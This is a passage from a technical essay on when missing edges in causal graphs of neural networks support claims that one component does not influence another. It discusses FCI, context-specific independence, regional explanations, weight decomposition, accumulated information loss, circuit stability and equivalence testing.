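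Sani and colleagues use these graphs to explain image classifiers without looking inside them. A classifier computes its prediction from pixels, but people want an explanation in terms of features such as wing shape. Nobody can be sure that a list of such features is complete, so any two of them might share an unlisted source with the prediction. Their method applies the FCI algorithm, which deletes edges after independence tests as PC does but allows for unmeasured sources. It marks the remaining edges in three ways:

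- **feature → prediction:** the feature is a cause of the prediction, possibly through other variables;
- **feature ↔ prediction:** the feature is not a cause, and the two share an unmeasured source;
- **feature ∘→ prediction:** the feature may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out an unmeasured source.

Sani and colleagues tested the method on generated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Both circles and horizontal bars made triangles more likely. They built the classifier so that its prediction depended only on the two kinds of bar, then left horizontal bars out of the list of features. FCI correctly drew a two-headed edge between triangles and the prediction, and marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction.

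FCI can rule out triangles as a cause of the prediction only because the data include circles, which influence triangles but are independent of the prediction. If triangles influenced the prediction, circles would influence it too, through the triangles. The prediction cannot affect what is in the image, so the association between triangles and the prediction must come from a common cause.

This reasoning assumes faithfulness, because it infers from the independence of circles and the prediction that neither influences the other. It also needs enough data, because FCI deletes an edge when a test fails to detect a dependence, and tests can easily miss weak dependences in small samples. Sani and colleagues also applied the method to a pneumonia classifier, using 240 chest X-rays. Three findings usually had edges into the prediction, while lung masses and nodules did not. With so few images,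 the missing edges are weak evidence that the classifier ignores masses and nodules.

Using FCI on the internal components of a network would be harder. A graph that includes the whole input breaks the assumption that no variable determines another. Leaving out the input avoids this, but then almost every pair of components shares an unmeasured source, so FCI may be able to rule out very few influences.

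An omitted source can also hide a real influence. Let H and E be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let A = H + E and C = A − 2H. Raising A by one raises C by one. But C equals E − H, which is independent of H + E, so A and C appear unrelated in a graph that leaves out H. Sani and colleagues find a similar problem with Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP. When a common source is missing from the features, a feature that affects the prediction can get a score of zero, even with a version of Shapley values meant to adjust for causal structure.

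### When an absent edge supports a causal reading

The absence of an edge from A to C supports the claim that A has no direct influence on C if the graph meets two conditions:

- C's list includes all its functional parents among the nodes, over a stated range of values. The range has to include combinations in which A varies while C's listed parents stay the same, even if ordinary runs never produce them.
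- If C reads from a component that is not a node, that component's own parents take its place on C's list. Otherwise A could influence C through the omitted component without any edge showing it.

If every list meets these conditions, the graph follows the computation. For its d-separations to be true independences, the nodes without parents must also be independent of one another. Separate nodes for the words of a prompt would fail this condition, because words in a text depend on one another, but a single node for the whole prompt would meet it. Error nodes in attribution graphs also fail it. A two-headed edge can record a dependence that comes from outside the graph.

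These conditions concern influence inside the network. An auditor may also want to know whether a feature the model ignores is irrelevant in the world, which is a separate question. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales alone responds to sales, although sales do not cause drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions that connect the two. They change one feature from 0 to 1 while holding the others constant, and average the effect on the model's prediction over a dataset. Their theorem states that this average is zero if and only if the feature is not a direct cause of the outcome in the world, provided that:

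- the data are faithful to the true causal graph;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

They show that when relevant variables are missing, features that are not direct causes can have nonzero effects. They say the causal reading becomes impossible if an unobserved direct cause has no observed parent or child among the features.

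Even when all four conditions hold, a direct cause can have an average effect of zero. Let X₂ be a fair bit, and let X₁ be 1 with probability 0.9 when X₂ is 1 and with probability 0.4 when X₂ is 0. The outcome is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, flipped 10% of the time. Every pair of variables is dependent, whether or not we condition on the third, so the data are faithful to a graph with all three edges. Changing X₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that the outcome is 1 by 0.8 when X₂ is 1 and raises it by 0.8 when X₂ is 0, so the average effect is zero although X₁ is a direct cause. To support an absent edge, the effect would have to be zero for each value of X₂.

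## What happens when an explanation holds only on some inputs?

A component may depend on another only on some inputs. Suppose S, A and B are independent fair bits, and Y copies A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. Researchers rarely explain a component on all inputs. They might explain Y on the inputs where S is 0 and, in a separate project, on the inputs where S is 1. Each of these sets is an input region, the subset of inputs that an explanation covers.

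When S is 0, Y equals A, so Y's list contains only A and the graph has no edge from B. When S is 1, the list contains only B and the graph has no edge from A. Both explanations are correct, and experiments that change A or B will confirm them as long as S stays the same.

If we build one graph for all inputs by keeping only the edges that the two regions share, the graph has no edges. It makes Y appear independent of A, B and S together, although they determine Y completely, which is an error of 1 bit.

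Taking the union of the edges works better. It gives A → Y and B → Y but no edge from S to Y, so the graph implies that S adds no information about Y once we know A and B. That is true on the half of inputs where A and B agree. When they differ, S alone determines Y. S therefore provides 1 bit on half the inputs, and the union graph has an error of 0.5 bits.

Neither regional explanation could include S, because S is constant within each region and so cannot help predict Y. Comparing S with Y across both regions would not reveal the edge either, since Y equals 1 in half of cases whatever the value of S. Suppose S records whether a loan applicant lives in a certain district, and A and B are two credit checks. The address determines which check counts, but an auditor who trusted the union graph would conclude that the address has no effect on the decision.

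Adding S to Y's list solves the problem, and the same approach works in general. Let R be a variable that indicates which region an input belongs to. Suppose each region has a sufficient list, meaning that within the region, Y is independent of its other predecessors given those on the list. By weak union, a sufficient list stays sufficient when we add predecessors to it, so the union of all the lists is sufficient within every region. The union together with R is then sufficient for all inputs. R has to come before Y in the order and needs its own list of parents.

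R also must not depend on Y. An auditor who looks only at rejected applications will find that nothing helps predict the decision, because the decision is always the same.

### Independence within a context

Adding S makes the graph sound, but Y now has edges from all three of the other variables. The graph no longer shows that Y ignores B when S is 0. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1996, give a way to express such facts. They build on the idea of a context, which *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) defines as an assignment of one value to each variable in some set. Y is independent of B given Z in the context S = 0 if

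P(Y | B, Z, S = 0) = P(Y | Z, S = 0)

for all values of B and Z that can occur with S = 0. Ordinary conditional independence given S and Z would require the same for S = 1.

Boutilier and colleagues call an edge vacuous in a context if the child does not depend on that parent there. Checking this means going through every setting of the child's other parents. For instance, if Y were the exclusive-or of A and B whenever S is 0, A alone would be independent of Y in that context, but the edge from A would not be vacuous.

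Boutilier and colleagues store the behaviour of each variable as a decision tree. For the switch, the tree tests S first, then either A or B. An edge is vacuous if its parent does not appear on any branch that agrees with the context, so the tree shows that B is irrelevant when S is 0 and A when S is 1. S is also irrelevant when A and B have the same value, but a tree that starts with S cannot show this. As they point out, the test never deletes a real edge but can miss a vacuous one.

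### Labels on edges

Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, avoid this limitation by writing the contexts on the edges themselves. The label on an edge lists the settings of the child's other parents for which the child is independent of this parent. The switch has three labelled edges:

| Edge | Label (where the edge is absent) |
|---|---|
| A → Y | S = 1, with either value of B |
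| B → Y | S = 0, with either value of A |
| S → Y | A and B both 0, or both 1 |

If a label covers every setting of the other parents, the edge is absent everywhere and we can delete it.

The alternative is to draw a separate graph for each context, as researchers in effect do when they study one region at a time. Pensar and colleagues compare the two approaches using an example about a guard who watches people arrive at a building. Spies always wear badges, visitors never do, and among workers, women wear them more often than men, so the edge from gender to badge is needed only for workers. An ordinary graph of the three variables requires 11 probabilities. Two graphs, one for workers and one for everybody else, require 9. A single graph with the label "spy, visitor" on the edge from gender to badge also requires 9, and it still shows the variable that distinguishes the contexts.

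Nyman, Pensar and colleagues (2013), in *Stratified Graphical Models*, do the same for undirected graphs and call each label a stratum. "Stratified" here refers to these contexts, whereas in a stratified protocol it refers to an ordering of the variables.

In one example, two labels should not be merged. X₃ is independent of X₂ when X₁ is 1, and independent of X₁ when X₂ is 1. An alarm that depends only on whether at least one of two sensors is on would behave this way. Once the first sensor is on, the second makes no difference, and vice versa. But deleting both edges would produce a graph in which the alarm depends on neither sensor.

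These models use variables with a limited number of values, but a network's activations vary continuously. *Stratified Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) extends the approach to normally distributed variables by dividing their possible values into regions and stating in which regions each independence holds.

### Reading a labelled graph in one context

To find independences in a particular context, Boutilier and colleagues delete the vacuous edges and then use ordinary d-separation. With labels, the procedure is:

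1. Choose a context, such as S = 0.
2. Delete each edge whose label includes every setting of the other parents that agrees with the context. S = 0 deletes B → Y. A = 1 does not delete S → Y, because B might be 0.
3. Apply d-separation to the remaining graph, with the context variables in the conditioning set.

They prove that every independence found in this way is real.

The context variables belong in the conditioning set because fixing them can create dependences. In a network, the switch is usually computed from other components. Suppose S is the exclusive-or of A and B instead of an independent bit. In the context S = 0, the edge from B to Y is absent, but A and B are equal, so Y always equals B. D-separation correctly accounts for this dependence, because S is a collider between A and B, and conditioning on it opens the path B → S ← A → Y. The missing edge implies that Y is independent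 of B only when we also condition on A.

The procedure can miss independences that hold across contexts. Suppose a postcode component A affects a fraud-risk component F only when S is 0, F affects the output only when S is 1, and A is independent of S. The graph contains the path A → F → output, which stays open under d-separation even if we condition on S. But the two edges are never active on the same input, so we can show that A is independent of the output given S by checking each value of S separately. Since A is also independent of S, contraction then implies that A is independent of the output unconditionally.

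Pensar and colleagues call this reasoning by cases. Boutilier and colleagues' paper includes a theorem that some distribution that fits the graph has only the independences their procedure finds. The example contradicts this theorem, because every distribution that fits this graph also has the extra ones. The procedure is still sound, but an auditor who wants to rule out a route should check every value of the switch before concluding that the route is open.

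### Different causal models for different inputs

Labels are useful only if we know the regions, and for a trained network we usually don't. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, try to learn which inputs a network processes the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, until it made no mistakes, and then asked what order it adds them in.

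Each hypothesis is a small causal model with one intermediate variable, P. In one of them, P is X + Y and the output is P + Z. This model has no direct edge from X or Y to the output, so under this hypothesis X and Y affect the output only through their sum.

To test the claim, the researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the part of the residual stream that is supposed to hold P from the second run into the first. If the inputs are 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 7, P changes from 5 to 6, and the network should answer 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. The researchers choose which part of the stream to copy using a training procedure called distributed alignment search. Results were similar for parts with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

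Through layer 4, the network held X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, only the hypothesis that P is the complete sum still worked. That hypothesis was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it is trivial, because it requires only that the copied part carries everything the input contributes to the answer. Between layers 4 and 11, every other hypothesis was partly accurate. P = X + Y did better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X when it processes Y but cannot attend to Z, which comes later.

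Pîslar and colleagues conclude that one layer can represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine the small models into a larger one that activates different intermediate variables depending on the input. For some inputs, it activates none and leaves the intermediate steps unspecified.

Assigning more inputs to a small model with internal structure makes a combined model a stronger hypothesis, but each of those assignments could be wrong. On the addition task and a second task in Boolean logic, the combined models were stronger hypotheses than the single models at every level of accuracy.

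The rule that assigns inputs to models has the same role as S. The edge from X to the output can be left out only for inputs that the rule assigns to the model with P = X + Y, and the rule depends on the input. A diagram that merged the small models but omitted the rule would repeat the union graph's error.

### Finding the inputs where an explanation works

An explanation with an average accuracy of, say, 70% could be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or somewhat wrong everywhere. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases by looking at individual pairs of inputs. They draw a graph whose nodes are inputs, not components, and connect two inputs if copying activations in either direction gives the predicted output. A well-explained region is a group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. They also train a classifier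 to predict which region a new input belongs to.

Their first test uses a GPT-2 Small model that they fine-tuned on strings of six tokens. The correct answer is

(o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ each compare a different pair of tokens and are true half the time. Starting with no intermediate variables, they looked for places in the network that hold the final answer. One place in layer 7 had an accuracy of about 0.78.

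Sorting the inputs explained the failures. In the well-explained region, o₁ and o₂ were almost never both true, so the answer almost always matched o₃, and the place in layer 7 held o₃. If that place holds only o₃, copying it gives the wrong answer when o₃ is false in the source and "o₁ and o₂" has different values in the two inputs. That happens for about 19% of pairs, which would give an accuracy of 0.81, consistent with the measured accuracy.

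The researchers then made "o₁ and o₂" a node, the same repair as adding S to Y's list. A second round of sorting separated o₁ from o₂. The resulting graph matches the formula above rather than "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", a different computation that always gives the same answers.

In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the name using the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs were connected. The well-explained region consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the six in between.

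A classifier given only the position selected a region with 90% accuracy, while one given learned features from inside the model reached 98%. Position therefore only approximately indicates where the explanation holds, and the more accurate features are hard to read from the prompt.

High accuracy within a region is weaker evidence if the variable being tested hardly varies there. The third test looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a city but not the city's country, continent or other attributes. Accuracy on new inputs was only 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Puyin and colleagues infer that the search had collapsed the attribute into a few coarse clusters. But if two cities share a language, copying activations between them should leave the answer unchanged, which would also happen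 if the copied part had nothing to do with language. Only pairs with different languages can show whether the part holds language, and most of those pairs failed.

The method also needs a hypothesis to start from, and Puyin and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. They expect that interactions between several variables could make large regions with high accuracy hard to find. An assembled graph combines explanations of many components, so its well-explained region might be much smaller than that of any single explanation in it.

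### Adding up explanations of single inputs

The smallest region an explanation can cover is a single input. Each attribution graph, for example, explains one prompt. Researchers want to combine many of these explanations into an account of the whole network, but an explanation of one input is easy to fit and may reveal nothing about how the network works.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for explanations made of weights. The researchers split the 24 weight matrices of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 "subcomponents", matrices that each read one direction in the activations and write one direction. About 10,000 of them ended up in use. A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs for each token, on average 205. The explanation of an input is its list of needed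 subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to construct perfect but worthless explanations. Each training input gets its own component, with weights chosen so that this component alone produces the right output for that input. One more component makes the total equal the network's real weights. Every input then has an explanation with a single component, but the explanations are only a lookup table that someone could construct without looking inside the network.

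For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3, and there are 100 training inputs. We could give each input its own component with weight 3 and add a final component with weight −297. The weights sum to 3, as required, and each input's own component gives the correct output for that input by itself. But if we combine the explanations of two inputs, the weight becomes 6 and both outputs are wrong.

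To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of the unneeded components, including part of a component, leaves the output almost unchanged. Each component has an importance g between 0 and 1 for a given token. In a test, its weights are multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays, and one with g = 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. The lookup table fails because an input's own component no longer gives the right output when another input's component is also present.

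If explanations meet this requirement, we can combine them. Anything that is only on the second input's list is unneeded for the first input, so keeping it must not change the first output. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so the union of the two lists works for both.

The requirement also covers the two copies. Removing both changes the output, so at least one has to count as needed. Two components that cancel each other create the opposite problem, because removing both is harmless but removing only one changes the output. Testing only what happens when all the unneeded components are removed at once would miss this, while testing every combination makes both components count as needed.

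A union of such lists can even recover the switch. One way for a network to compute it is

Y = max(0, A − S) + max(0, B + S − 1)

When S is 0, the weights that read S have no effect, so an explanation of such an input can leave them out. But when S and A are 1 and B is 0, removing those weights changes Y from 0 to 1, so they are on the list for that input and therefore in the union. The regional explanations of Y omitted S because S never varied within a region. Removing the weights that read S, however, has the same effect as setting S to 0, which takes the network out of the region where S is 1.

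Testing every combination of thousands of subcomponents is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues train with random combinations and with adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. When they trained with random combinations alone, the optimiser could still find removals that left the remaining subcomponents reproducing the output worse than chance.

Even with adversarial training, the explanations are only moderately robust. The KL divergence between the original and the altered output was 0.83 with 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, assuming natural logarithms. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model confidently wrong.

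Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is the right goal. A network may contain more circuits than neurons, in which case the inactive circuits each add a little noise to the computation. If 10,000 of them each contribute 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. But an adversary could remove all the negative ones, leaving about 5,000 that add up to about 50. This would change the output, although it seems reasonable to call each circuit unneeded. To make this kind of selection harder, Bushnaq and colleagues require the optimiser to use the same value of r for a subcomponent across a whole batch of texts.

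They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and that they do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations. They suggest considering which removals people will realistically perform, and on which inputs. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it is harder for an auditor to apply, because the auditor may need an absence to hold on inputs that nobody thought to test.

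Even a fully robust union would establish only which subcomponents are necessary for the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between subcomponents, but they note that these graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another, not the function that relates them. Their gradient-based scores can underestimate an influence that passes through an attention head whose attention is already concentrated on one position. The removal test would not detect an edge omitted for this reason, because it removes whole subcomponents and never tests the connection between two that are both necessary.

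## How much error builds up when weak edges are dropped?

Verma and Pearl's protocol guarantees a sound graph only if a component's omitted predecessors give no further information about it once we know its kept parents. Most methods for assembling graphs instead drop edges with small scores, so an auditor needs to know how wrong a graph can be after many small omissions.

### Two measures of error

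Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the number of bits that Y adds, on average, to what Z already tells us about X:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the entropy of X given Z, the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Z. The measure is zero exactly when X is independent of Y given Z. For component i, paᵢ denotes the kept parents and oᵢ denotes all the omitted predecessors together. The omitted information is εᵢ = I(Xᵢ; oᵢ | paᵢ). For scale, two fair bits that agree on 51.9% of inputs instead of 50% have 0.001 bits of mutual information.

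The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which ACDC uses to compare output probabilities, can also measure how far a joint distribution Q over all the components is from the true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The distribution that a graph implies is the product of each component's probabilities given its parents:

P_G(x) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

*On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) proves that this distribution has the smallest divergence from P of all the distributions that fit the graph. Any remaining divergence therefore comes from the missing edges, not from badly chosen probabilities.

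### The omissions add up

The divergence between P and P_G is the sum of the omitted information over all the components:

1. Any joint distribution is a product of each variable's probability given all its predecessors, so P(x) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ, oᵢ).
2. Dividing by P_G(x) gives a product of ratios, P(xᵢ | paᵢ, oᵢ) / P(xᵢ | paᵢ).
3. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaged over P, the term for component i is I(Xᵢ; oᵢ | paᵢ).

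So D(P ‖ P_G) = Σᵢ εᵢ, which *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) states as a proposition. If every list is exact, the sum is zero and P_G equals P.

The same sum bounds the error in any independence that we read from the graph. If d-separation implies that A is independent of B given C, that independence holds in P_G but may not hold in P.

1. Ignoring the other components cannot increase the divergence. On A, B and C alone, P and P_G therefore differ by at most Σᵢ εᵢ.
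2. Consider every distribution of A, B and C in which A is independent of B given C. These are the distributions that fit the fork A ← C → B. By the previous result, the closest of them to P has a divergence of I(A; B | C).
3. P_G is one of these distributions, so its divergence from P is at least I(A; B | C).

Together, these steps give

I(A; B | C) ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ

*Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (Kenig, 2021) proves this bound by a different route for variables with finitely many values. The violation sometimes equals the whole sum, so no smaller multiple of the sum would hold in every case. For a particular statement, though, we only need to include the components it mentions and their ancestors in the sum, because removing the rest of the graph does not affect the statement. This helps little with statements about the output, because most components are usually its ancestors.

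### A thousand small omissions

If 1,000 components each omit 0.001 bits, the bound is 1 bit. Two binary variables can never share more than 1 bit of information, so the bound places no further limit on them.

The real error can also be large. Let A be a fair bit that records whether a loan applicant lives in a certain district. Suppose that 1,000 components each agree with A on 51.9% of inputs, independently given A, and that the output is their majority value. An analyst who drops the 1,000 weak edges from A gets a graph in which A is independent of the output. But the output matches A about 88% of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.47 bits.

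Every implied independence is guaranteed to hold to within 0.01 bits only if the 1,000 components omit at most 0.00001 bits each on average. Two fair bits share about that much information when they agree on 50.2% of inputs.

The total error can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large, and Knittel and Pfister's variance scores have the same problem. Suppose a trigger fires on one input in 10,000 and forces a component to be 1, while on all other inputs the component is a fair coin flip. Omitting the trigger adds only 0.0001 bits to the total error. But when the trigger fires, the graph still gives the component about an even chance of being 0. *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion* (Choi, Chan and Darwiche, 2012), which studies deleting edges to make calculations faster, warns that an approximation with a small divergence can become a bad one once we condition on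 unlikely evidence.

### Why scoring edges one at a time does not control the total

*A Variational Approach for Approximating Bayesian Networks by Edge Deletion* (2012) scores each edge by the divergence that deleting it alone would cause, then deletes the lowest scorers. EAP also scores edges individually and drops those with the lowest scores. According to Choi and colleagues, earlier work had shown that the divergence from deleting one edge equals the conditional mutual information between its two ends, given the child's other parents. The total divergence is exactly the sum of these values if no node loses more than one incoming edge. Assembled graphs rarely meet this condition, since most of their components lose thousands of incoming edges.

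Dropping edges that are each weak can discard all the information about an output. For example, if the output is the majority value of 1,001 independent fair bits, knowing one of them raises the chance of guessing the output from 50% to about 51.3%, so each bit alone carries about 0.0005 bits of information about it. With a threshold of 0.001 bits, an analyst would delete all 1,001 edges. The output would then have no parents, although its inputs determine it completely, and the omitted information would be 1 bit. The individual scores add up to only 0.46 bits, so their sum understates the loss.

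ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place, so the errors it measures add up to the total. When the other 1,000 inputs are kept, an input matters only if they are tied, which happens 2.5% of the time, so the first deletion adds 0.025 bits of error. Each later deletion adds less than the one before. A limit of 0.03 bits per deletion would therefore allow all 1,001 deletions, for a total error of 1 bit. ACDC's threshold τ has this weakness because it limits the increase at each step and not the running total.

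Near-copies are even worse. Suppose W is a fair bit, and U and V each match W except for independent errors on one input in 1,000. All eight combinations of values can occur, so the intersection property holds. But U and V each add only 0.009 bits about W once the other is known, while deleting both edges loses 0.998 bits. As the errors become rarer, each edge's score approaches zero and the joint loss approaches 1 bit. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Kenig, 2023) uses a different example to prove that no fixed multiple of such scores bounds the joint loss. The bound from the previous part avoids this problem because εᵢ covers all of a component's omitted predecessors together.

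### Continuous activations need noise or rounding

The omitted information is infinite in almost every realistic case, because activations take continuous values and the network computes them exactly. Suppose C = A + 0.001B, where A and B are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and C's list contains only A. Anyone who knows A and C exactly can work out B to any number of decimal places, so I(C; B | A) is infinite even though B hardly affects C.

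Adding a little random noise to C makes the measure finite. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the omitted information is

½ log₂(1 + 0.001² / σ²)

This is 0.007 bits when σ is 0.01 and 0.5 bits when σ is 0.001, so a figure in bits is meaningless unless the analyst states the noise level. Rounding C to a fixed number of decimal places also keeps the measure finite, but the analyst must then state the step size.

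The noise or rounding must be part of the computation, not only of the recorded data. Suppose B copies A and C copies B, so the correct list of C's direct inputs contains only B. If the analyst rounds B only in the records, the exact value of A reveals digits of C that the recorded B lacks, and A seems to be missing from the list. If the network itself rounds B before C copies it, the list is exact again. This changes the network slightly, so the analyst should check that its outputs stay almost the same.

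Rounding also makes the omitted information easier to interpret. If the graph includes the whole input, a component's predecessors together determine its rounded value, so εᵢ equals H(Xᵢ | paᵢ), the uncertainty that remains once we know the parents. Suppose we round a component to "on" or "off", and a rule that uses only its parents predicts it correctly on 99% of inputs. The omitted information can be as high as 0.08 bits, so for 1,000 such components the total could reach 81 bits. To guarantee at most 0.001 bits for a component, the rule could be wrong on only about one input in 15,000. Knittel and Pfister's ranking test for their short lists is far less demanding.

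### Effects that a test fails to detect

The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of omitted information is known, but in practice analysts estimate dependences from a sample. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that algorithms such as PC are only as reliable as the tests they use to remove edges. A test's reliability depends partly on its power, the chance that it detects a dependence that exists.

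The usual test assumes independence and rejects it only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) says that researchers in practice assert independence based on such tests. This is the wrong default for somebody who relies on missing edges, because less data leads to more missing edges. If two fair bits agree on 51.9% of inputs, a test at the usual 5% level with 400 inputs detects the dependence only about 12% of the time. If a graph had 1,000 real edges like this, the test would delete about 880 of them.

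Larger samples reveal smaller effects but cannot show that an effect is exactly zero. *Faithlessness in Gaussian graphical models* (2024) reports the criticism that no finite sample can distinguish near independence from exact independence. It would take about 290,000 inputs to measure the 50.2% agreement from the earlier calculation with a standard error half as large as the excess over 50%.

### How much circuits change from sample to sample

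Circuit discovery scores are also estimates from a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studies how much they vary, using three standard tasks with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

The exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small was computed for each prompt in the task with two names. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But an error of that size can easily move an edge that scores near the cut-off to the other side of it.

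The researchers then created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 28% of the edges in each are missing from the other. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of examples.

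Newly generated datasets produced more similar circuits than bootstrap samples did, with an average index of 0.790. This is surprising, because two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. The bootstrap figure may overstate how much a circuit would change if somebody repeated the study with new prompts.

The circuits found also depended on the settings. For the task with years, seven configurations of EAP and related methods found circuits of 10 to 33 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One of these circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit.

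Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report such stability figures. They note that their index treats all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery would score badly. But an auditor may be relying on the absence of a peripheral edge. If that edge is missing from the published circuit but appears in 40 of 100 bootstrap circuits, its absence is probably due to the particular sample used. If it is missing from all 100, the result is stable but may still be wrong, because resampling similar prompts will not correct EAP's failure to detect effects where the gradient is zero.

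### Testing for an absence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect is absent. The analyst sets a tolerance and first assumes that the effect is at least that large. The test supports absence only if the data rule out this assumption, meaning the upper confidence limit for the effect is below the tolerance. With too little data, the conclusion is "not shown" rather than "absent".

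*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses an "equivalence" test that works differently. It starts by assuming that a circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and a circuit passes unless the data contradict this. The two circuits built by hand passed, and all four circuits found in trained transformers failed. The failures are informative, but a circuit could pass just because the test used too few examples. With ten examples, a circuit that outperforms the model 70% of the time would pass a test of this kind about 85% of the time.

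Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, provides the confidence limits that a proper equivalence test needs. The analyst runs random tests, scores each from 0 to 1, and estimates the average score for the declared inputs and interventions. Unlike ordinary confidence limits, these stay valid even if the analyst keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good enough. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of tests and the range of the scores. Another, based on betting, gives narrower limits when the scores vary little.

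He tried the method on circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with two names. He scored each circuit by the share of normal behaviour that returned when he copied its heads' activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. The circuits' average scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was about 0.070 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.005 with betting. Certifying that the largest circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour took 1,875 tests with Hoeffding's inequality and 102 with betting.

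The choice of interventions can affect whether a claim passes testing. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee removed the half of one layer's units that varied least. When he swapped each remaining unit with probability 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify that the smaller network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. When he raised the probability to 0.5, the two networks agreed only about 69% of the time.

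Asiaee's experiments certify large effects, but his stopping rule also covers scores where smaller is better, as with a missing edge. To test for an edge from A to C, the analyst could draw a random input and a random replacement for A, hold C's other inputs fixed, and record whether C changes by more than a stated amount. If the analyst plans 299 tests in advance and C never changes that much, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all such tests would change C that much. For 1,000 missing edges, the analyst can use the Bonferroni correction, one of the options Asiaee suggests, which divides the 5% chance of error equally among the edges. Each edge then needs 986 tests, for a total of nearly a million.

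Certifying each missing edge separately still does not limit the error from dropping them all. In the majority vote, replacing one input with a random bit changes the output in only 1.3% of tests. With a tolerance of 2%, all 1,001 missing edges would pass given enough tests, but replacing all the inputs at once changes the output half the time. The analyst should therefore replace all of a component's omitted predecessors together. This also takes far fewer tests, because there is one claim to test per component instead of one per edge.

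These tests measure shares of interventions, so the bound in bits does not apply to their results. To use the bound, the analyst can instead estimate how often a rule based only on a component's parents mispredicts the component's rounded value. An upper limit on this error rate gives an upper limit on εᵢ. Certifying a limit of 0.001 bits for a single on/off component in this way would take roughly 45,000 inputs without an error.

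## Can interventions show that an edge is really absent?

Suppose a component Y computes A OR B, and A and B are both on for every prompt in a test. Cutting only one of the edges into Y leaves Y on, because the other input keeps it on. Someone who tests the edges one at a time will find that neither matters and delete both, even though cutting both turns Y off.

More prompts would not fix this error, although they would fix a sampling error. A is a functional parent of Y because it determines whether Y is on when B is off, but the test never examines A with B off. An analyst who intervenes on the network directly therefore gets the same wrong answer as the analyst in the earlier example with two copies of a bit, who only recorded activations.

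### Redundant causes

In the counterfactual account of causation, A causes Y if Y would not have happened without A. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take this account for granted and ignore its known weaknesses. One weakness is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each enough by itself. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so under this account neither rock counts as a cause.

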